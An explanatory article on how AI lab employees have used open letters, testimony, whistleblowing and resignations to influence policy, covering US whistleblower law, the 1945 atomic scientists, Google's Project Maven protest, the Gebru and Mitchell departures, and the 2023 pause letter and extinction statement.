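# How AI researchers have broken ranks with their employers to influence national policy

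## How an AI lab employee can speak out, and what stands in the way

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2018, some of their researchers have tried to change how governments treat AI, often against their employers' wishes. They have written open letters, testified to lawmakers, blown the whistle and resigned publicly. Here, an insider is a current or former employee of an AI lab, and a whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public. The law protects only some whistleblowers. Most of this has happened in the United States, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters.

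Lawmakers listen to insiders because the labs hold facts that outsiders cannot check, such as how a model behaved in tests before its release, which safeguards failed, and how much time the safety staff had. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the labs had "substantial non-public information" about the limits and risks of their systems, weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and no obligation to share any with civil society. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) add that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones with the expertise to recognise its dangers. Governments can also get information in other ways, such as through outside audits and testing before release, but the United States mostly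 did not require these when Bullock and Arnold wrote.

Evidence from other industries supports the idea that employees see trouble first. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud there, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The comparison probably makes AI insiders look slightly more reliable than they are. Fraud leaves records that an investigator can check against a legal definition, whereas a researcher who believes that the next model will be dangerous is making a forecast, and a colleague with the same access may disagree.

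### The routes, from cheapest to most costly

An employee with a concern has seven main routes, ranked here by what each usually costs the person who takes it.

1. An internal memo goes to a manager, a safety committee or the board. The author breaks no confidence and keeps the job, but the company alone decides whether to act.
2. An open letter puts a group's demand before the public. Signing anonymously lowers the risk, and also the weight of the signature, since readers cannot check who stands behind it.
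3. Support for a bill means backing a law in public, sometimes one that the employer opposes. It need not involve any secret.
4. A report to a regulator puts confidential facts before an official who may have the power to investigate.
5. Testimony to a legislature is a statement under one's own name, with questions afterwards from politicians who may be hostile.
6. A leak passes confidential material to the press. A source whom the company identifies can expect dismissal and possibly a lawsuit.
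7. A public resignation gives up salary, future shares and access to the lab in return for attention and more freedom to explain.

The ranking is rough, because a leaker who is never identified suffers no penalty, while an employee who objects internally can lose their job soon afterwards. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right.

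People often start with the internal routes and then move to the external ones. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. Employers retaliated, by dismissal or other punishment, in 57 to 67% of cases (a range because the public record has gaps). These figures need care because the study drew its sample from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose disclosures had succeeded. Those lists would leave out any concern that a manager quietly fixed, so the study cannot show how often a first internal report is enough.

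The 2024 letter gives a small indication that current lab employees see more risk in speaking out than former ones do. Four of the five signatories who still worked at a lab withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the usual terms for these choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and revisited them in a 1980 essay of the same title. Exit means leaving an organisation that has got worse. Voice means staying and complaining or protesting in the hope of changing it. Loyalty is the attachment that makes it harder for people to leave even when they are free to go, which gives voice time to work.

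The threat of quitting can give employees' objections more weight. Suppose that six engineers ask their lab for a two-week delay to finish testing a model. If no other company would hire them, their manager can launch on schedule without fear of losing them. If each has an offer from a rival, and the lab would need six months to replace them, the delay would do less harm than their departure, so the manager may agree to it before anyone resigns. The engineers lose this leverage once they leave, because the lab then has little to gain from the delay.

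Hirschman first assumed that speaking out takes time and effort that most people would rather leave to others. He later thought this view was too timid, because some people see taking part as a benefit in itself when the public interest is at stake. He observed that customers stop buying a food that tastes worse, but protest about one that endangers health. Speaking out also conveys detailed information, while leaving silently conveys almost none, so a researcher who quietly moves to another lab gives lawmakers nothing they can use. One who resigns publicly both leaves and speaks out, but loses the access that made their views worth hearing, and what they know about the lab's models goes out of date within months.

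A later article, *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that easier exit does not always mean stronger voice. It says leaders should respond to discontent both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, and that the problems arise in between. Many lab employees are plausibly in this middle position, because rivals want to hire them but they would give up a lot by leaving.

### What holds employees back

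American employment is mostly "at will", which means a private employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Courts in many states forbid dismissals that offend a clear public policy, and whistleblowing sometimes qualifies. But the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the research group where Bullock and Arnold published their case for protection, points out in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that even a worker with a lawyer struggles to predict whether it will, because so much depends on the court and the facts.

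Contracts add a second restraint. A nondisclosure agreement forbids someone to reveal an employer's confidential information. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even criticism based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against whistleblowers, but an employee who expects to win may still fear the lawsuit. The Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, concluded in *Protections For Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that nondisclosure agreements may discourage employees from speaking out even when no court would enforce them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this is because employees do not know which terms are void.

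Trade secret law applies whatever the contract says. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Someone who wrongfully discloses one can be sued or even prosecuted. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has granted immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to newspapers, or disclosures about conduct that the employee does not suspect is illegal.

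Money can also deter staff from speaking out. Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity (company shares or share-like units), which employees earn in stages. A person who leaves normally forfeits any equity not yet earned, known as "unvested" equity. Ganz and Koch report median pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If these self-reported figures are right, the median engineer's equity is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Earned shares in a private company are also hard to sell, so staff wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and controls. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI's exit contracts had put even vested equity, the part already earned, at risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also treats a rise in a company's market value as a collective reward that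 can encourage staff to censor themselves.

Employees on work visas who are dismissed can lose the right to stay in the country, possibly before any court has heard their claim. Ganz and Koch say that non-citizens make up a large proportion of the AI workforce. Damage to professional reputation is harder to measure. In Beri and Baker's sample, whistleblowing damaged the career prospects of 43 to 57% of whistleblowers. Few labs do comparable work, so interviewers at the next one will know of an applicant's reputation for going outside the company.

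### Dangers that break no law

The largest gap in the law is that ordinary American whistleblower statutes protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are legal. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, matters most because most of the companies are there. It is strong for a law of its kind, barring employers from punishing a worker who reports a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. But it does not protect a worker who reports a grave risk that breaks no law or regulation.

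Bullock and Arnold illustrate the problem with an invented case. A lab's safety test reveals that a new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results to the public. An inventive prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster. Before one, it is unclear whether the lab has broken the law, or whether the law would protect an employee fired for confidentially reporting the results to a government agency.

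Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry. It covers railway employees who report hazardous conditions, for example, but generally not AI researchers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from federal employees. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that protections are generally stronger in the public sector, although private companies build most of the models. Insiders can try to raise a safety concern under securities law by arguing that the company misled investors. But Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Basu in *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* that a potential whistleblower does not want to "take a guess" at whether an issue is financial enough for the securities regulator.

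Because finding risks is a safety researcher's job, an employer can argue that a researcher who reported a dangerous result was only doing assigned work and did not make a protected disclosure. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech", and state laws differ in how they treat them.

None of this limits what legislators can write. Illinois and New York already protect private employees who report certain public dangers. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies a version of this protection to AI, as would several bills in Congress. But almost nobody proposes protecting employees who go to the press. Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger laws, note that international best practice protects public disclosure of urgent or grave dangers, but they advise American legislators against such protection because it has no precedent in the United States. The protections reformers are asking for would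 therefore largely not cover open letters, leaks or public resignations.

### Why companies need secrets

Labs have good reasons for confidentiality, including safety. A model's trained parameters, or "weights", are a file that a thief can copy. A detailed public account of how a model helps with a weapon or a cyberattack could help a criminal or a foreign state reproduce the result. LawAI also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the people who know them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, because their rivals would soon have the results.

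People inside a company also need some privacy to argue candidly. Safety staff have to raise alarms that may prove false, and managers have to weigh options they will reject. If any draft may become a news story, people will write less down, which leaves both the company and a later investigator worse off. Public accusations can also be unfair. The employee may have seen only part of a decision, or hold a grudge, and the company may be unable to rebut the accusation without revealing more secrets.

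These are strong arguments against indiscriminate publication, but they are much weaker against a confidential report to an official who can keep a secret. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that trade secrets should be protected. It also accepts that employees should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once such a channel exists. Until then, it argues, they should be free to go public. A nondisparagement clause is harder to defend on any of these grounds, because it forbids even criticism that reveals no confidential information.

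### From a warning to a law

A federal bill can fail at many points, and an insider's warning helps at only some of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a bill introduced in the House or the Senate normally goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones receive attention. The committee may hold a hearing, but a bill can advance without one. If a majority of the committee approves the bill, it still needs time on the floor, which majority leaders largely control in the House and must usually negotiate in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes three-fifths of its members, so a minority can block a bill that most senators support. Both chambers must pass identical text, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds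 of the votes in each chamber. Any bill that has not become law when the two-year Congress ends has to start again, and the present Congress ends in January 2027. Sponsors sometimes skip part of this process by attaching a proposal to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers by September 2026.

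An employee who speaks out can succeed in three ways, by getting attention, changing the company or bringing about binding policy. Attention means news coverage, a meeting with a legislator or an invitation to testify. Company change means that a lab alters a contract, a release date or a procedure, which can happen quickly because it needs no vote. Binding policy means a statute, regulation or court order that a company cannot abandon when its managers or competitors change. The first two can happen without the third, as they did with OpenAI's exit contracts. Press coverage in 2024 led the company to apologize and promise to remove the criticized terms from future contracts, but, as LawAI observed, the law that had allowed those terms did not change.

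## Earlier cases: atomic scientists in 1945 and Google staff from 2018

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb tried to change American policy twice within a year. In the summer of 1945 some of them secretly asked the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but they failed. That autumn they campaigned publicly against a bill that would have given the army a large say over atomic energy, and Congress passed a different law. Many of the same people took part in both attempts, so who they were does not explain the difference in outcome. The Google staff who protested against a military contract in 2018 were closer to today's AI insiders because they worked for a company. Their protest changed the company's decision but not national policy.

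### The secret appeals of 1945

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the atomic bomb. On 11 June 1945, a committee of seven there, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect America's lead for only a few years, since the basic science was common knowledge and Soviet physicists could work out the rest. It added that the United States could not monopolise the world's uranium. The committee expected an arms race to start as soon as America revealed the bomb, unless nations agreed to control it, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for such an agreement. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The committee thought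 early use would be even less wise if international control looked hopeless, because America would gain by delaying the arms race while it built up a stockpile.

The committee, which claimed no authority on foreign policy, wrote because its members were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which everyone else was unaware. AI insiders gave much the same reason in 2024.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever read the report. The Interim Committee,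 which advised him on atomic energy, had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

The Interim Committee had four scientific advisers: Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. They replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that atomic power raised. They had a point, since knowing how a bomb works did not qualify them to predict how the Japanese cabinet would react to seeing one explode on an island. But their own advice was also a judgement about how to end the war, so the same argument counted against it.

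Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, then tried to reach President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the final version of 17 July. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels, which were controlled by men who wanted to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, an army deputy, and then Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

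Secrecy also kept the number of signatures down. Groves told workers only what their own jobs required, so many did not know they were making a bomb. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, the military stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, telling him scientists had no business applying political pressure.

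The scientists also disagreed with one another. The historian Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, describes a counter-petition at Oak Ridge whose organisers accused Szilard of endangering the project's security. He also argues that later writers have exaggerated the dissent. The Franck Report allowed for America using the bomb after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. Szilard's petition allowed for its use if Japan refused an ultimatum. Kirstein concludes that Szilard's position did not differ much from the government's actual policy. If so, reading the petition might not have changed Truman's decision. The Allies did issue a public ultimatum on 26 July, although it did not mention the atomic bomb or what would happen to the emperor.

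It is hard to establish what consequences the signers faced. Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, without success. Officials drew up lists that graded the signers as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, infers that the lists were used for retaliation, but Kirstein finds no evidence of a purge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers continued in weapons work. Many could not get a security clearance, but others refused the work on moral grounds, so the small number who stayed does not show how much retaliation there was.

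### The public campaign against the May-Johnson bill

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August made the weapon public, and Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The May-Johnson bill, introduced on 3 October 1945, proposed a commission of military and civilian experts. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could face ten years in prison. Military lawyers had drafted the bill, and according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it and wanted civilian control, less secrecy and an international agreement on atomic weapons.

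The army had unintentionally helped the scientists to organise. The science writer Garisto explains that the Manhattan Project had gathered them into a few large laboratories and connected them as never before. When the bill appeared, Chicago sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and Oak Ridge telephoned New York. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. The scientists also formed a federation with a small office and one secretary. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists their allies, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation. These groups had members in far more places than the few thousand physicists did.

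Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House committee in charge of the bill, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul it. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that kept atomic energy out of military hands and encouraged the sharing of scientific information. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946, the House passed an amended version on 20 July, and Truman signed the McMahon Act, officially the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August. The act put a civilian commission in charge of both nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear technology.

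The final Act was much less open than McMahon's first draft. In February Groves had leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, says the leak served to crush the campaign against secrecy. By April a Senate committee had given the military an official liaison role and added strict rules on "restricted data", a new legal category of atomic secrets. The House then added FBI checks on everyone with access to such data, and raised the penalty for misusing it or for espionage to death or life imprisonment. The scientists had attacked the May-Johnson bill partly because it threatened people with ten years in prison. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied Congress, called the Act "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. International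 control failed altogether, and by September 1946 the chief American negotiator was telling Truman that it seemed nowhere in sight.

### Why the second attempt went better

Timing partly explains why scientists had more influence over the May-Johnson bill than over the use of the bomb. Franck delivered his report eleven days after the Interim Committee had recommended using the bomb, and Szilard finished his petition less than three weeks before Hiroshima. Opponents of the May-Johnson bill started work within days of its introduction, before most members of Congress had taken a position.

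The end of wartime secrecy mattered at least as much. The Franck Report's cover warned that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime, so the scientists who wrote it could not appeal to newspapers, voters or Congress when officials ignored them. By the autumn they could discuss the bomb's political consequences in public without revealing how to build one.

The scientists also had a bill to oppose. In the summer, a president and a handful of advisers could decide on their own to use the bomb, but a law needed majorities in both chambers, which gave the scientists many more people to persuade. McMahon's bill gave doubtful legislators an alternative to vote for. Agreement among the experts seems to have made little difference, since Oppenheimer, the most famous of the scientists, was on the other side both times.

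How much of the result the scientists themselves caused is less certain. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that Congress and Truman rejected the May-Johnson bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pushed in particular. Wellerstein calls them "a formidable lobby", but also stresses that McMahon saw atomic energy as a chance to make his name. Other officials had their own reasons for wanting civilian control. The historian Lee (2022), in *Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace*, describes how Truman's budget director, Harold Smith, argued for an entirely civilian agency answerable to the president. Smith was not following the scientists' lead, and in a parallel dispute over research funding he told senators it was his duty to keep them "from making a mistake in the field of public administration".

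Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill about two months before he approved Smith's position on atomic energy in January 1946, so the approval cannot explain why he dropped it. But Smith's involvement suggests that the bill would have met some resistance inside the government even if no physicist had campaigned against it. The scientists' largest contribution was probably to stop a bill that its sponsors had expected to pass quickly, which gave McMahon, Smith and the civic groups time to shape its replacement.

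### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon develop AI to analyse drone footage. The work was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon described as a way to turn its huge volume of data into "actionable intelligence", according to Global News. Diane Greene, a Google director, insisted that the technology would not be used for lethal attacks. Many staff were not reassured, because software that picks out objects in surveillance footage could plausibly also help choose targets.

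By early April more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces its two demands, that Google cancel its part in Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". The employees made a moral argument and also warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent.

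That warning soon became more credible. Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, relayed Gizmodo's report that some employees had quit in protest. The Software Ethics Casebook puts the number at about a dozen and adds that more than a thousand AI researchers signed a letter of support. For a company of Google's size, thousands of discontented staff were a more serious problem than a dozen departures, because rivals were hiring and outside researchers openly supported the staff. Google decided not to renew the contract.

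In June 2018 Pichai published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the list covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was a real concession, but a narrower one than the staff had asked for. The pledge might not have ruled out Maven itself, because a company could argue that the main purpose of software for sorting drone footage is intelligence.

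None of this changed national policy. The Pentagon could still give the work to another company, and the staff had not asked Congress for a law. They had addressed their letter to Pichai, who could grant its demands, but he or a successor could later reverse that decision.

Google removed the list from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The new text promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called the replacement vague and said it would allow work on weapons and surveillance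 (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025).

Google's reasoning has some merit. Elected governments have armed forces that will use AI whether or not Google supplies it, and if Google refuses, a less careful company may do the work. Staff could reasonably accept this argument and welcome the change, but those who disagreed had no way to challenge it, because the pledge was neither a contract with them nor a rule that a regulator could enforce.

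By 2026, staff pressure had weakened. Google signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that employees now appeared to have limited leverage. That year, Anthropic and the Pentagon also went to court over which limits an AI company may put on military use of its models.

### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

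Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social harms of the technology. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics about large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that training such models uses a great deal of energy, that the models absorb racist and sexist language from the internet, and that readers can mistake their fluent text for understanding. Google was building these models for its own products. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, saying that it ignored research on reducing these harms and that the authors had not left enough time for internal review.

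Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. According to the account reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), the reason was an email to colleagues in which she questioned the company's commitment to diversity. In both Google's version and Gebru's, she had threatened to leave and Google decided when she left.

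Within days, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her. On 16 December, a group of the company's AI researchers sent management a list of demands. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that the group wanted Megan Kacholia, a vice president, removed from their reporting line, an explanation of the dismissal, and openness about how Google reviewed staff papers. The last demand had the most bearing on public policy, because if a company can block its researchers' findings about its products, legislators who rely on published research will see only the findings it allows to be published.

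Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Press reports said she had been using a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. These accounts can both be true, because someone gathering evidence for a complaint may well break a rule against copying files, and an employer may enforce a legitimate security policy more eagerly against a critic. Mitchell testified in the Senate in 2024.

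Politicians noticed the dispute but did not legislate. In December 2020 nine members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Pichai asking whether Google would review Gebru's dismissal and what its policies were on publishing research. In June 2021 Clarke and nine House colleagues asked Google's parent company to audit its record on racial equity, according to Clarke's office, and five Democratic senators made the same request. Such letters can embarrass a company but, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel an answer.

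About two weeks after Mitchell's dismissal, a group of Google employees published a letter calling the firings a matter of "urgent public concern" and urging Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection for AI researchers, VentureBeat reported. In the Maven letter, employees had asked Google to restrain itself, but now they wanted legal rights that the company could not withdraw. Congress did not act on the letter. The same demand became widely known three years later because of OpenAI's exit contracts.

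### The Silenced No More Act

California did pass a law on a related complaint, though the campaign for it began at Pinterest. In June 2020 Ifeoma Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks, who had worked on public policy there, publicly accused the company of race and sex discrimination. Ozoma spoke despite having signed a nondisclosure agreement. A 2018 state law already prevented many legal settlements from hiding the facts of sexual harassment or sex discrimination, but it did not cover race, so Ozoma could lawfully discuss her claim of sex discrimination but not her claim of race discrimination. She took the problem to Connie Leyva, the state senator behind the 2018 law, and worked with her on a bill to close the gap.

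The result was the Silenced No More Act, which the governor signed in October 2021 and took effect the following January. It extended the protection to every kind of workplace harassment and discrimination that California law forbids. It also covers contracts offered to departing staff, in which a nondisparagement clause must now state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Gebru's departure kept race and retaliation in the technology industry in the news while legislators considered the bill, but Ozoma's campaign contributed more directly to it. She had experienced a specific defect in an existing statute first-hand, and she had a legislator willing to amend it.

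The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 was narrower than California's law. It made some gag clauses unenforceable, but only in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, and only if the employee had agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. California's law still let employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that did not involve unlawful acts at work. It allowed a researcher who left a California lab in 2022 to describe racial discrimination there whatever the exit contract said, but it gave the researcher no right to warn that the lab's next model was dangerous if the model broke no law.

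## 2023: the first public warnings and the government's response

In the spring of 2023, politicians were only starting to think about advanced AI. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and millions of people were using it. Between March and May, a think tank published a letter asking the labs to pause, the researcher Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading labs signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. These events were not a single revolt by AI insiders, because most of the letter's signatories worked outside the labs, and the lab employees who signed the statement agreed with their own chief executives. Only Hinton gave up a job to speak, and he had no complaint against his employer.

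### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new laws and institutions, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. It quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might be important "at some point" before training future systems, and said that point had come.

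Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories when the letter appeared, and by 5 May there were 27,565. The Future of Life Institute published a list of the most prominent ones that day, mostly professors, company founders and heads of nonprofits, with three researchers from DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and would announce a rival lab that summer, also signed. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Someone shared the letter before its planned release, and people added false names to it.

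No lab announced a pause. CNN (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but did not think it was "the optimal way" to address the issue. On 16 May he testified before a Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024), where Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, asked the witnesses whether they supported the pause. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to do so in the next six months. This came close to what the letter had asked of OpenAI, but the company could change its plans and outsiders could not check them. Altman also said he preferred safety standards that a model must meet to a "calendar-clock pause".

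Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, did not defend its call for a pause either. He told Hawley he had taken it "spiritually, not literally", and that companies needed to stop releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, worried that America's adversaries would move ahead during a pause. Senator Cory Booker pointed out that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to call attention to the problem. The letter did draw attention, and within eight weeks a senator had asked the head of OpenAI, who was testifying under oath, about its main request.

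### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's research on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, had won him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He had worked part-time at Google for a decade and was a vice president there. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told the company in March that he was leaving, and spoke to its chief executive before The New York Times published an interview with him on 1 May. CNN reported that he said he had left to speak freely about the risks, not to criticise Google. He also said that Google had acted responsibly.

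Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Few people in the field had less to fear from an employer, yet he still felt his job limited what he could say. In Hirschman's terms, loyalty kept him from using his voice until after his exit.

Hinton had once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but he had changed his mind. He revealed no secrets and accused nobody of breaking a law. He argued that companies should not make their systems much larger until they understood whether they could control them. He thought that only global regulation could stop the race between companies and countries, but that such regulation might be impossible because nobody could tell who was working on the technology in secret.

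Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up little by leaving Google, since he was 75 and left on good terms. His warning also included no specific proposal for legislators to adopt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, adds that Hinton had no public backlash against AI to draw on at the time. It is hard to trace any government measure to his resignation alone, partly because he signed a second warning four weeks later.

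### The statement on extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its one sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no law, agency or deadline. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts shared them, and a longer text would have given people more reasons not to sign.

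The signatories included the chief executives of the three leading labs: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Members of their staffs also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and several senior researchers at Google DeepMind. So did Hinton, Bengio and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

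An OpenAI researcher who signed the statement took little risk, since the head of the company agreed with it. The statement still made later dissent easier, because a lab could hardly call an employee's fear of extinction absurd when its chief executive had publicly shared it.

### Britain and the European Union

Two European leaders quoted the statement as a reason to act. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September, then called for a global framework for AI and an expert body modelled on the UN's climate panel. She also urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly, but the Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the statement could not have prompted it.

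On 26 October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement and argued that when "the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks", leaders had a responsibility to act (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because only the companies were testing them. He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, responded in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023) that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

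The warnings were only one influence on Sunak. His government had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. He also met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street six days before the statement. The lab chiefs could persuade him in private, so the public statement may have served mainly to justify a policy he already favoured.

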